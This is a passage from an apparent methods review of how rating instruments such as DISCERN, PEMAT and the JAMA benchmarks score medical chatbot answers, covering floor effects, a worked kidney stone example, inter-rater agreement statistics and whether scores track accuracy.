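Questions 9 to 15 need little reinterpretation when the user has asked about treatment. A rater can look for a risk or an alternative in a chatbot's reply as in a leaflet. The questions are harder to apply when the user has asked about something else, because Charnock limits Questions 9 to 11 to the treatments that a text describes and gives no rule for a text that describes none.

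Dolu, Ay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ChatGPT-4 as an Online Outpatient Assistant in Puerperal Mastitis Management*, graded 15 replies in Turkish about breast inflammation in breastfeeding women. The replies averaged 27.4 out of 75 on the first 15 DISCERN questions, but five surgeons gave them an average of 22.7 out of 25, classed as "excellent", for qualities such as accuracy and safety. DISCERN scores averaged about 31 for replies about treatment and prognosis, 25 for symptoms and diagnosis, and 23 for general information. Only two questions were about treatment and two about general information, so the exact gaps mean little, but higher scores for treatment replies would be expected from DISCERN's design.

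The chatbots in the anaesthesia study also scored poorly on the treatment items. The researchers point out that many parents' questions were factual or practical, so there was no reason for the replies to list alternatives or describe the risks of doing nothing. The solution most faithful to DISCERN is to use it only for questions about treatment. If a team applies it to every question, the scores partly reflect which questions the team chose.

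### The JAMA floor effect

A floor effect occurs when nearly every text gets the lowest possible score, so the scores don't separate good texts from bad ones. The JAMA benchmarks show a severe floor effect when applied to chatbot answers. In the anaesthesia study, ChatGPT and DeepSeek scored 0 out of 4 on all 33 replies, while Copilot averaged 0.70, Perplexity 1.00 and Gemini 1.03. Almost all of these points came from attribution, with scores near zero for authorship, disclosure and currency. Yet the raters judged more than 90% of each chatbot's replies to be accurate.

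Other studies have found much the same. All 15 replies in the mastitis study scored 0, as did ChatGPT's answers to every type of question in *Assessing information provided via artificial intelligence regarding distal biceps tendon repair surgery*. Newer models also scored low. The highest average in *A cross-sectional evaluation of large language model chatbot interfaces*, a September 2026 study of answers about shingles, was 0.91. In the phimosis study, which has the clearest breakdown, none of the 60 replies met the criteria for authorship, disclosure or currency. Perplexity met the attribution criterion in all 15 of its replies and Copilot in 14, while ChatGPT and Gemini never did.

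Researchers disagree about what causes the zeros. Dolu and colleagues call them an inherent limitation of ChatGPT's output. The anaesthesia researchers attribute them largely to a mismatch between chatbots and criteria written in 1997 for static websites, and call for new instruments designed for language models. For three of the four criteria, the second explanation is more convincing, since a generated reply has no human author or update to report. Blinding can add to the problem. In *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing varicose veins questions*, the team removed branding and interface details before the raters saw the text, so the raters could not see which company owned the chatbot, as a user could.

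The same team nevertheless makes a reasonable case for keeping the benchmarks as a "structured proxy" for visible attribution rather than a measure of transparency in general. The five chatbots it tested averaged between 0.00 and 0.25, and it argues that such scores still reflect something that matters to patients, who get few clues for checking a claim or telling guideline advice from a plausible mistake. It wants chatbots to date their answers and name the guideline behind each one, with its year. The anaesthesia researchers add that comparisons between chatbots remain valid because every model is scored on the same criteria.

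This defence works for attribution. On the other three criteria, the comparison is fair but doesn't distinguish between chatbots, because they all fail. The total out of 4 then records only whether the reply displayed sources, which researchers could report directly. They would also need to report the search settings. Gemini earned a point on nearly every reply in the anaesthesia study in December 2025 but on none in the phimosis study in July 2026, whose researchers had no record of whether search was on. In August 2026, Ying and colleagues left search on by default, and Gemini's median was still 0.

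### Pictures and layout

PEMAT handles missing features better. Items 16 to 19 are about the clarity of pictures and tables, and the rater marks them "not applicable" if a reply has none. But items 15, 23 and 26 don't have that option. They require a visual aid or a practical tool, such as a checklist, wherever one would help, so the rater has to mark "disagree" if they can think of a useful one that is missing.

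This matters most for actionability, because a plain-text reply without calculations or charts has only five applicable items. If it lacks both a tool and a picture where they would have helped, it can score at most 3 out of 5, or 60%, which is below the customary 70% threshold however clear its instructions are. In the telesurgery study, only about 3.5% of replies included a visual aid.

Ordinary patient materials often fail these items too. *Childhood Obesity Prevention and General Practice* applied PEMAT to 114 Australian resources for children and families. They averaged 87% for understandability but only 66% for actionability, and fewer than half of the eligible resources met the items on summaries, visual aids or practical tools. Since the difficulty is not unique to chatbots, and a chatbot can write a checklist even if it cannot draw, there is a good argument for keeping these items.

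The user's question also affects PEMAT scores. In *Large language models and child mortality*, four chatbots answered public questions about why young children die. Their overall median was 0.77 for understandability and 0 for actionability, which the researchers interpret as a lack of clear guidance. The questions may explain some of the gap, since a correct answer about a cause of death may not call for any action. If a text describes no action, the rater must still mark "disagree" on the item about addressing the user directly when describing actions.

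It can also be unclear whether a chatbot answer counts as very short. Shoemaker and colleagues class a text as very short if it has no more than two paragraphs and fits on one page, and a rater can then leave out the items on short sections, headings and a summary. Chatbots often write a sentence or two, a bulleted list and a closing remark. If each bullet counts as a paragraph, the answer is not very short and those three items apply.

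A rater cannot give credit for explanations that the user could have asked for. Shoemaker and colleagues do not accept a definition available only through a link, because readers may not follow it. By the same logic, a chatbot that uses the word "ureter" without explaining it should lose the mark, even though the user could ask what it means.

EQIP also has items that may not suit a chatbot answer. The anaesthesia researchers often marked the items on illustrations, space for notes and patient involvement as inapplicable and excluded them from the score. Excluding all three leaves 17 of the 20 items, so each is worth 5.9 percentage points instead of 5. Ying and colleagues did not allow exclusions, but for some items they let raters accept an equivalent feature that suited the question. Scores on layout items also depend on the formatting raters see. The anaesthesia team removed some of the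 formatting for blinding, so its raters did not see exactly what a parent would have seen.

### One reply, a set of replies or a conversation

Most studies rate each reply as if it were a complete leaflet. *Evaluation and Comparison of Large Language Model Responses to Frequently Asked Questions*, on knee pain, acknowledges that this adapts DISCERN from its conventional use. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots’ Responses* is similarly explicit about PEMAT. It rated each of 132 dental replies as a fixed, standalone text and drew no conclusions about how the chatbots handle a conversation.

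Grading a chatbot's replies together instead of separately can change the score a great deal. A leaflet on varicose veins might cover causes, stockings, laser treatment and what happens if the patient does nothing. The varicose veins study spread these subjects over 20 questions, one of which was whether the veins can get worse without treatment. Suppose only the reply to that question covered the outcome of no treatment. It would get 5 on DISCERN's Question 12 and the other 19 replies would get 1, for an average of 1.2. A rater who read all 20 replies as a single document would give that document 5. Comparing the average reply with a leaflet is therefore unfair to the chatbot.

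Rating the whole set also has a drawback, because few patients would ask all 20 questions. A conversation is closer to real use, and both Dolu and colleagues and the anaesthesia researchers list the lack of follow-up questions as a limitation. But the quality of a transcript depends partly on the user. A well-informed patient who asks about risks, alternatives and sources could get a high-scoring transcript from a mediocre chatbot. Researchers would need to script the follow-up questions and decide whether to count information that the chatbot gives only when asked.

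For now, the single reply is probably the most practical unit to grade, provided that researchers describe the result as a rating of a first answer. *Patient Facing AI Chatbots in Digital Orthodontic Education* treats PEMAT scores in a similarly limited way, as experts' judgements of clarity and practical usability and not as a measure of how well a chatbot counsels patients.

### A worked example

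The following reply is invented. Suppose that a user asks "How are kidney stones treated?" and a chatbot, without searching the web, produces this:

> Treatment for a kidney stone depends on its size, where it is and how much trouble it is causing. Many small stones come out within a few weeks without treatment, and a painkiller such as ibuprofen, if it is safe for you, can ease the pain while you wait. Tamsulosin relaxes the tube between the kidney and the bladder, which may help the stone to pass, but it can make you dizzy. Shock waves sent through your skin can break the stone into pieces small enough to pass. You can usually go home the same day, but some people need another session. In a ureteroscopy, a surgeon passes a thin telescope up through your bladder to remove the stone or break it up. This usually clears the stone, but there is a small risk of infection or injury. You need to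 be seen at a hospital straight away if you have a fever, keep vomiting or cannot pass urine. Otherwise, your doctor can advise which treatment suits your stone.

A strict rater applies the DISCERN handbook literally. A lenient rater accepts the user's question as the answer's aim and judges balance only by the wording, so that an answer without sources doesn't lose marks for balance too.

| DISCERN question | Strict | Lenient | Reason |
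|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear aims | 1 | 4 | No opening statement; the user's question gives a topic but no limits |
| 2. Achieves aims | skipped | 5 | The reply covers what the user asked |
| 3. Relevant | 4 | 4 | Realistic, but nothing for pregnant readers, for example |
| 4. Sources | 1 | 1 | None |
| 5. Dates | 1 | 1 | None |
| 6. Balanced | 3 | 4 | Fair wording, but no sources |
| 7. Further help | 1 | 1 | No organisation or reading named |
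| 8. Uncertainty | 3 | 3 | "May" and "usually", without discussion |
| 9. How treatments work | 4 | 4 | Missing for ibuprofen |
| 10. Benefits | 5 | 5 | One for each treatment |
| 11. Risks | 4 | 4 | Missing for ibuprofen |
| 12. No treatment | 5 | 5 | Small stones often pass |
| 13. Quality of life | 2 | 2 | Only the same-day return home |
| 14. More than one option | 5 | 5 | Several options |
| 15. Shared decisions | 3 | 3 | Suggests asking the doctor, but not what to discuss |
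| 16. Overall | 3 | 5 | See below |
| **Total** | **45** | **56** | |

Under Charnock's guidelines, the rating for Question 16 depends on how many of the other marks are 4 or above. The strict rater gave six high marks and five low ones, which points to a 3. The lenient rater gave nine high marks out of 15, a majority, which points to a 5. In the phimosis researchers' bands, the reply is "fair" by the strict rater's total and "good" by the lenient rater's. Questions 1 and 2 account for eight of the 11 points between the totals. If the strict rater's missing mark for Question 2 were replaced with the average of that rater's other marks, the strict total would be 48, which is still "fair".

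Now suppose the chatbot had searched the web, and the same sentences carried numbered links to two dated pages, with full details at the end. The marks for sources, dates and further help all rise to 5, and the strict rater can raise balance to 4. The strict total becomes 60, and the lenient total becomes 68, which rates as "excellent". The same medical advice can therefore score anywhere from 45 to 68.

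PEMAT requires less judgement, but the doubtful items still matter. The strict rater ignores the user's question and counts each bullet as a paragraph. The lenient rater treats the question as a title and the reply as very short. Neither rater applies items 6, 16 to 19, 24 or 25, because the reply has no numbers, pictures, tables or calculations.

| PEMAT item | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose evident | 0 | 1 |
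| 2. No distracting content | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Everyday language | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Medical terms explained | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Active voice | 1 | 1 |
| 7. No calculations expected | 1 | 1 |
| 8. Short sections | 1 | not applicable |
| 9. Informative headings | 0 | not applicable |
| 10. Logical order | 1 | 1 |
| 11. Summary | 0 | not applicable |
| 12. Visual cues | 1 | 1 |
| 15. Visual aids where useful | 0 | 0 |
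| **Understandability** | **8 of 12 (67%)** | **8 of 9 (89%)** |
| 20. At least one action | 1 | 1 |
| 21. Addresses the user directly | 1 | 1 |
| 22. Manageable steps | 0 | 0 |
| 23. Practical tool where useful | 0 | 0 |
| 26. Visual aids for instructions | 0 | 1 |
| **Actionability** | **2 of 5 (40%)** | **3 of 5 (60%)** |

Both raters mark the reply down for lacking a diagram of the kidney and bladder, a dose for the painkiller, and a list of questions to take to the doctor. The strict rater also fails the headings, because Shoemaker and colleagues give "Medicines" as an example of a poor one. On item 26, the strict rater can imagine pictures of the warning signs, while the lenient rater doubts that a picture would help anyone follow the instructions. The reply falls below the customary 70% threshold for understandability with the strict rater and passes comfortably with the lenient one.

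## How closely do raters agree when they grade chatbot answers?

The strict and lenient raters of the kidney stone answer were invented, but real raters also disagree. In chatbot studies, published reliability figures for DISCERN and its shortened versions range from −0.30 to 0.98. Careless or untrained rating explains only part of this variation. Studies also use different statistics, some of which fall when the answers are similar in quality, however careful the raters are.

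### Kappa, weighted kappa and AC1

Kappa corrects for agreement by luck as follows:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

*Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* defines chance agreement for kappa as *p₁p₂* + (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*). For a PEMAT item, *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares of texts that the first and second raters mark "agree". Two raters who each mark 90% of texts "agree" would match on 82% of them by chance.

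AC1, devised by the statistician Kilem Gwet, uses the same formula with a different chance term. If *p* is the average of *p₁* and *p₂*, chance agreement is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is only 18% for the same two raters. According to *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, Gwet objected to kappa because its chance term can reach 1, when he believed it should never exceed 0.5.

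PEMAT's active-voice item, with its kappa of 0.40 despite 88% agreement, shows how much this matters. The same raters also agreed on 88% of materials about whether the purpose was evident, but there kappa was 0.71. The chance terms can be worked out from these figures, and so can the share of materials that got the more common answer, if both raters used that answer equally often:

| | Purpose evident | Active voice |
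|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 88% | 88% |
| Materials with the more common answer | about 71% | about 89% |
| Chance agreement in kappa | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| **Kappa** | **0.71** | **0.40** |
| Chance agreement in AC1 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| **AC1** | **0.80** | **0.85** |

The AC1 values calculated this way match those PEMAT's developers published. The raters disagreed equally often on both items, but kappa is lower for the active-voice item because nearly all the materials got the same answer, which left the raters few differences to detect.

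*High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 when one answer accounts for more than 60% of cases. But AC1 can overstate agreement. Two raters who never read the texts and marked 95% of them "agree" at random would match about 90% of the time. Their kappa would be 0, correctly showing no agreement beyond chance, but their AC1 would be 0.90. It therefore makes sense to publish both statistics, along with the number of texts that got each answer. The usual labels for kappa, such as "moderate" and "substantial", do not apply to AC1, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out.

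The choice of agreement statistic matters more when problems are rare. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two vascular surgeons checked 110 chatbot answers for signs of clinical risk. They gave the same rating to 108 answers (98.2%), but kappa was only 0.49, with a confidence interval from just below 0 to 1. These figures would fit if both surgeons flagged one answer and each flagged one more that the other had passed. In that case, they agreed on only one of the three answers that either of them flagged, yet AC1 would be 0.98.

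Weighted kappa, which suits scales with more than two points, has its own formula:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Weighted kappa assigns a penalty to each pair of ratings based on how far apart they are. With linear weights, the penalty is the distance between the ratings, so it is four times as large for a 1 against a 5 as for a 4 against a 5. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the distance squared, so it is 16 times as large. When two urologists used DISCERN to rate Grok 3's information on bladder cancer, ordinary kappa was 0.0 and weighted kappa was 0.335.

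### The ICC and similar answers

Researchers normally use the ICC for total scores. In the model that *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* sets out, each score is the sum of an overall average, an effect of the text, an effect of the rater (some raters mark higher than others) and leftover error. If *T*, *B* and *E* are the variances of the last three, there are two main versions of the ICC:

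absolute agreement = *T* ÷ (*T* + *B* + *E*)

consistency = *T* ÷ (*T* + *E*)

The consistency version ignores a constant gap between raters. Suppose *T* is 100, *E* is 9, and one of two raters always marks 10 points higher than the other, so *B* is 50. The ICC is then 0.92 for consistency and 0.63 for absolute agreement. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains that consistency is enough for ranking, but comparing scores with a fixed threshold requires absolute agreement. Chatbot studies that call answers "fair" or "good" rely on such thresholds, so they need absolute agreement.

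Both versions of the ICC depend on how much the texts differ. Suppose no rater scores consistently higher than another and their errors have a variance of 9, so a typical error is 3 points. If they grade a mixture of good and bad leaflets whose true scores have a variance of 100, the ICC is 100 ÷ 109, or 0.92. If they grade chatbot answers whose true scores have a variance of 9, the ICC is 9 ÷ 18, or 0.50. The raters are equally careful in both cases, but with the chatbot answers their errors are as large as the differences between the texts. Statisticians call this problem restricted range.

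Real leaflets and web pages can vary this much. *Assessing the availability, readability, and content of online patient Education materials* used DISCERN to grade 60 texts about pain treatment from cancer centres' websites. Scores ranged from 24.5 to 61, with a standard deviation of 9, and the ICC was 0.872. If that ICC is for a single rater, the two reviewers' error variance was about 11. The same error variance would give an ICC of only about 0.45 for chatbot answers whose true scores had a variance of 9.

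A low ICC is a problem for anyone trying to tell which of two similar answers is better. But it does not show that the raters were careless, and researchers cannot fairly compare it with an ICC from a more varied set of texts.

### One rater or an average of several

An ICC can describe the reliability of one rater's scores or of a group's average score. The average is more reliable because random errors partly cancel out. Averaging over *k* raters reduces the error variance from *E* to *E* ÷ *k* and, in the absolute-agreement version, also reduces *B* to *B* ÷ *k*.

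To convert one kind of ICC into the other, let *r* be the ICC for one rater and set the total variance to 1. The texts then account for *r* of the variance and error for 1 − *r*. Averaging over *k* raters leaves *r* unchanged and reduces the error to (1 − *r*) ÷ *k*, so the ICC of the average is:

*R* = *r* ÷ (*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *k*) = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. Solving it for *k* gives the number of raters needed to reach a target *R*:

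*k* = *R*(1 − *r*) ÷ (*r*(1 − *R*))

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) published both kinds of ICC in *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, so their results can be used to check the formula. Five clinicians graded 252 answers about diabetic kidney disease. On the GQS, the ICC for one rater was 0.678. From this, the formula predicts an ICC of 0.913 for the average of five raters, which matches the published figure.

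*How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* also gives both. Its three raters judged answers about recovery from back surgery on criteria such as quality and patient safety. The table shows how many raters would be needed to reach 0.75 and 0.90, common thresholds for "good" and "excellent" reliability, calculated from the one-rater ICCs in these two studies.

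| Rating | ICC for one rater | Raters needed for 0.75 | Raters needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient safety, back surgery | 0.246 | 10 | 28 |
| Quality, back surgery | 0.524 | 3 | 9 |
| GQS, diabetic kidney disease | 0.678 | 2 | 5 |
| DISCERN, diabetic kidney disease | 0.841 | 1 | 2 |

Most chatbot studies have two or three raters. That is enough for DISCERN if raters agree as closely as Yu's team did, but far from enough for the safety ratings in the back surgery study, where the average of three raters reached only 0.494. The formula also assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If all the raters misread an item in the same way, perhaps because they trained together, adding more raters like them raises the ICC without making the scores more correct.

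### What the chatbot studies found

Most recent studies report high agreement between raters. The table shows results from seven studies, all published in 2026. *Reliability and readability of five AI chatbots for concussion health advice*, *Can large language models be trusted?*, which is about perinatal depression, and *Comparative evaluation of large language models for esophageal cancer patient education* each had two raters. *Evaluation of AI Chatbot Responses to a Standardized Patient Query* graded answers to one question about a rare autoimmune disease of the nervous system. The table also includes the studies by Yu's and Zhong's teams and *Evaluation of Five Large Language Models for Parental Education in Pediatric Anesthesia*.

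| Topic | Kind of ICC given with the result | DISCERN | EQIP | JAMA | GQS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic kidney disease | one rater, absolute agreement | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Blood vessel disease and surgery | one rater, absolute agreement | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.90 (weighted kappa) | 0.83 (weighted kappa) |
| Rare autoimmune disease | absolute agreement | 0.90 | – | – | – |
| Concussion | none | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
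| Perinatal depression | none | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Children's anaesthesia | none | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Oesophageal cancer | none | 0.85 (modified version) | 0.83 | – | 0.86 |

PEMAT results are similar. The ICC for understandability was 0.84 in both the oesophageal cancer study and the study of the autoimmune disease.

The 0.79 for DISCERN in the perinatal depression study isn't labelled as a figure for one rater or for the average of two. If it is the average, the figure for one rater is about 0.65. Both figures are available for two trained coders who used Brief DISCERN, a six-item short form, with 0.91 for one coder and 0.95 for the average. These figures measure consistency, though, so they would be just as high if one coder always gave higher marks than the other.

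Other studies found much less agreement. Vinufrancis, Al Hussein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Quality and Reliability of AI-Generated Responses to Common Hypertension Queries*, asked two hospital physicians to grade ten answers from ChatGPT and ten from ChatSonic. The physicians used the GQS and a modified DISCERN with five yes-or-no items. On the GQS, kappa was 0.02 for ChatGPT and 0.27 for ChatSonic. On the modified DISCERN, it was 0.08 for ChatGPT and 0.04 for ChatSonic.

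The raw ratings show that these low figures have different causes. One physician gave a 4 or 5 on the GQS to two of ChatGPT's ten answers and the other to nine, so they must have disagreed about at least seven of the ten. For ChatSonic, one physician gave a 4 or 5 to all ten answers and the other to nine. They agreed on nine out of ten, but a kappa calculated on that split would be 0 because one of them put every answer in the same group.

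In the bladder cancer study, two consultant urologists each filled in one DISCERN form for each of five chatbots. The published ICCs range from 0.339 for Grok 3 to 0.791 for ChatGPT 4o. Recalculating from the urologists' marks reproduces both figures only when the marks are compared across the 16 DISCERN questions within each chatbot. These ICCs therefore measure how far the urologists agreed about which questions a chatbot did well on, such as low marks for sources and high marks for describing treatments, but not whether they could tell a good chatbot from a bad one.

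On that question, the urologists' totals point in opposite directions:

| Chatbot | First urologist | Second urologist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 55 | 42 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 53 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49 | 45 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 49 | 47 |
| Grok 3 | 46 | 58 |

The first urologist scored Claude highest and Grok lowest, and the second did the reverse. Grok came first in the published ranking, with an average of 52, because the second urologist gave it 58. Raters can also reach similar totals while disagreeing on individual questions. The two totals for DeepSeek are only 2 points apart, but the urologists gave different marks on nine of the 16 questions.

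In *Quality and Usability of Prostate Cancer Information Generated by Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, Al-Khanaty, Santucci and colleagues (2026) had two blinded urologists rate five chatbots. The ICC was 0.712 for DISCERN and 0.841 for PEMAT understandability. The paper does not state which kind of ICC these are. If they describe the average of the two raters' scores, the DISCERN ICC for a single rater would be 0.55. The published results contain only one pair of DISCERN totals per chatbot. The urologists gave Gemini 52 and 61, a larger difference than the 8.5 points between the highest and lowest chatbot averages.

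Al-Khanaty and colleagues could not calculate an ICC for actionability, because the raters marked so many items "not applicable" that the scores hardly varied. Both urologists gave three of the chatbots 0%. For Copilot and for Perplexity, one urologist gave 0% and the other 20%.

### Why agreement varies so much

Training probably helps. Yu's five raters had a 90-minute training session, then practised on 30 answers to questions outside the study and discussed any item they had interpreted differently. Zhong's raters went over borderline cases before they started. Both teams reached high agreement on DISCERN. In *Evaluation and Comparison of Large Language Model Responses to Frequently Asked Questions*, the study of knee pain, four orthopaedic surgeons graded answers without any calibration, and their one-rater ICC, converted from the published averages, was at most 0.41 for any chatbot.

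But these studies differ in much more than training. Stronger evidence comes from before-and-after results on websites and leaflets. Bernstam and colleagues' raters, for example, agreed on far more criteria once they had working definitions. Some calibration may also be too brief to improve agreement. In *A Cross-Sectional Study of Large Language Models in Lung Cancer Information Delivery*, Önal and Temiz Bekce (2026) calibrated their two raters on three sample answers, and the ICC for modified DISCERN was still only 0.365.

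Consensus can mean that raters discussed practice texts before scoring, which is a form of training and leaves their later scores independent, or that they discussed the study texts themselves, which makes the scores agree by design. In *Assessing Readability and DISCERN Quality of Osteoporosis Education Materials*, three experts had an ICC of 0.87 on DISCERN totals before they met and 100% agreement afterwards. Only the first figure measures reliability. The discussion may well have improved the scores, but it can't show whether three other experts would have given the same ones.

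The two raters in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Effectiveness for Arabic Dry Mouth Patient Education* agreed on 94.1% of their PEMAT judgements, with a kappa of 0.767. They disagreed on only one item, whether the material gave a summary, and settled it by following PEMAT's scoring guidelines. Raters may skip that item when a text is very short, so they were likely to disagree if one read the rule more strictly than the other.

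Medical expertise does not guarantee agreement. The physicians in the hypertension study were specialists in internal medicine, and the bladder cancer raters each had more than ten years' experience with the disease. By contrast, the three residents who graded answers in *Assessment of the information quality of chatbot technologies on orthodontic miniscrews* agreed closely, with ICCs between 0.93 and 0.98 on a modified DISCERN. Expertise may still help, since the expert panel in the original DISCERN test agreed more closely than the members of self-help groups did. But that panel had helped write the instrument, and knowing how to apply the items may matter more than knowing the disease.

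**The number of items** should affect agreement in theory, because random errors on separate items partly cancel in a total, much as they do across raters. Some results fit this: the same orthodontic residents had ICCs of only 0.60 to 0.79 when they gave each answer a single overall rating, and Yu's raters agreed less on the one-item GQS than on DISCERN. But the GQS had the higher ICC in the anaesthesia and perinatal depression studies, and using five items did not improve agreement among the hypertension raters.

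Agreement probably depends more on what an item asks. The JAMA benchmarks have only four items, and in the lung cancer study the two surgeons agreed on them perfectly, with an ICC of 1.000. JAMA scores for chatbot answers vary mostly with whether the answer shows its sources, which any rater can see. Judging whether an answer is balanced or discusses uncertainty well is much more subjective.

Restricted range explains some of the lowest agreement figures. In the lung cancer study, the same two surgeons graded the same 30 answers after the same calibration, but the ICC was 0.365 for modified DISCERN and 0.883 for PEMAT. Training and expertise cannot explain that gap. Önal and Temiz Bekce attribute it to the subjectivity of DISCERN, and they may be right. The narrow range of scores may also have contributed. The modified DISCERN averages for the three chatbots were 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, with standard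 deviations of 0.2 to 0.3, and so little variation can lower the ICC even when raters give similar scores.

The opposite happened in *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information*, where three clinicians graded 24 answers about cancer operations. Average DISCERN scores ranged from 47 for DeepSeek to 72 for Gemini, and the ICC was 0.95. Even fairly rough marking would separate chatbots that far apart. The 0.95 also appears to be the reliability of the three clinicians' average score. If so, the ICC for a single clinician would be about 0.86.

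The knee pain study allows a more direct test, because it gives the middle half of each chatbot's scores. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, that range and the ICC together give an estimate of the surgeons' error variance:

| Chatbot | Middle half of DISCERN scores | ICC, average of four raters | Estimated error variance for one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.0–55.3 | 0.733 | 16 |
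| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 51.0–57.5 | 0.666 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.5–57.3 | 0.420 | 42 |
| Grok 4 | 54.3–56.8 | −0.304 | 18 |

The surgeons' errors were about as large for Grok as for GPT-5. Grok's ICC is negative because its 17 answers scored so nearly the same that the errors outweighed the differences between them. Gemini's scores were as spread out as GPT-5's, so a narrow range of scores does not explain its result. The surgeons' error variance was more than twice as large for Gemini, which suggests they disagreed more about its answers. With only 17 answers per chatbot, these estimates are rough.

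With an error variance of 16 to 42, one surgeon's score for one answer was typically off by about 4 to 6.5 points. The chatbots' median scores differed by less than 2 points. Reporting the error in points would help readers more than reporting an ICC alone, because the error, unlike the ICC, does not depend on how much the answers vary.

The chatbots can still be compared despite errors of this size, because random errors largely cancel over 17 answers and four raters. But a surgeon's preference for one chatbot's style would not cancel, however many answers that surgeon graded, and the bladder cancer totals suggest that such preferences can be strong. The knee pain ranking was also fragile, because the difference between chatbots was significant when the researchers averaged the four surgeons' scores (p = 0.002) but not when they used the median (p = 0.381).

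## Do higher scores mean more accurate or more usable answers?

The four surgeons who graded answers about knee pain could have agreed perfectly without showing that any of the advice was correct. *Evaluation and Comparison of Large Language Model Responses to Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledges this. The surgeons did not check the answers for factual errors, unsupported statements or harmful recommendations, and the paper presents their scores only as ratings of information quality. A patient would still expect a high-scoring answer to be more accurate than a low-scoring one, or at least more useful. To justify that expectation, researchers need evidence of construct validity:

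- Scores should go up and down with related measures. Texts with higher DISCERN totals should contain more of what clinical guidelines recommend, and fewer errors.
- Scores should not depend on unrelated features. DISCERN has no questions on readability, for example, so its totals should not simply follow reading grade. *Assessing Quality, Readability, and Transparency of Online and AI-Generated Information* found no significant correlation between the two on websites about type 2 diabetes. It included only four AI-generated texts, too few for the same test.
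- Scores should predict what happens when people read the text, such as whether they understand their options or know when to see a doctor.

### What DISCERN was designed to detect

Charnock rules out using DISCERN to assess accuracy, but says it can detect "the most common causes of inaccurate or unreliable information". A text may be out of date (Question 5) or biased (Question 6), or may leave out some of the available treatments (Questions 6 and 14). It may also give readers no way to check its claims (Question 4) or to find out more (Question 7). A reader without medical training cannot judge whether a claim about a heart drug is true, but can see that a leaflet has no date or sources.

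Warning signs in a text can only help predict errors if both result from the way someone produced it. An organisation that looks up the research before writing a leaflet can easily list it at the end. One that relies on memory, or wants to sell something, is more likely both to make mistakes and to leave out references. A reference list therefore suggests that the writer took care, though it doesn't make the leaflet correct.

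Inferring accuracy from a score can go wrong for any single text. Suppose the invented kidney stone answer had stated that stones usually come out without treatment whatever their size, which is false for large ones. The strict rater would still give it 5 for describing what happens without treatment, and its total would still be 45.

*Large language models and child mortality* and *Evaluation of large language model-generated medical information on idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* both overlook the handbook's limit. The fibrosis paper, about a disease that scars the lungs, states that it used DISCERN to evaluate accuracy and comprehensiveness. The child mortality paper also describes a median DISCERN score of 34 out of 80 as generally high reliability, although 34 is "poor" in the usual bands.

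### Quality scores and accuracy on websites

The best evidence that DISCERN totals track correct content comes from *Website Quality Indicators for Consumers* (Griffiths and Christensen, 2005), a study of 24 depression websites chosen to range from obscure to prominent. Griffiths and Christensen gave each site a point for every recommendation in an Oxford depression guideline that it correctly endorsed, up to 20. Two other health professionals and three consumers with a history of depression then rated the sites with DISCERN. The professionals' totals correlated with the guideline scores at 0.80 and the consumers' at 0.62.

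With so few sites, the true correlations could plausibly be from about 0.59 to 0.91 for professionals and 0.29 to 0.82 for consumers. But different people gave the two kinds of score, so the correlations can't be explained by one rater liking a site and scoring it high on both.

The results for individual questions fit the theory of warning signs less well. For both groups, the question on relevance correlated most strongly with the guideline score (0.88 for professionals and 0.68 for consumers). Answering it partly means judging whether the treatment recommendations are realistic, which takes some knowledge of the subject. The question on dates correlated most weakly (0.37 and 0.18), though dates are a visible sign that a lay reader can check.

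The guideline score also measured coverage more than correctness. A site gained points for endorsing the right recommendations but lost none for false statements elsewhere. The average was only 3.6 out of 20, so the sites differed mostly in how much of the guideline they covered. DISCERN also gives points for coverage, so the correlation is good evidence that it can distinguish a full account of treatment from a thin one, but weaker evidence that it can detect errors.

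Several other features predicted the guideline score about as well as the consumers' DISCERN totals did. PageRank, Google's automatic measure of how many important pages link to a page, had a correlation of 0.59 with the guideline score. Sites run by organisations averaged 6.1 on the guideline score and those run by individuals 1.5, which works out as a correlation of about 0.6. Sites with a disclaimer averaged 7.0, and those without averaged 1.2. These results fit a common cause, since an established organisation tends to have better content, a disclaimer and many incoming links. They also suggest that a lay reader could have predicted the guideline score about as well by checking who ran the site.

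Griffiths and Christensen cite three earlier studies that compared health professionals' DISCERN ratings with scientific quality. Two found a significant association, and the third found no clear relationship.

Measures of transparency tracked the quality of content less well than DISCERN did. *Quality of web based information on treatment of depression*, a survey published in the *BMJ* in 2000, compared a transparency score based on the JAMA benchmarks with three measures of content, including a guideline score, and found no correlation with any of them.

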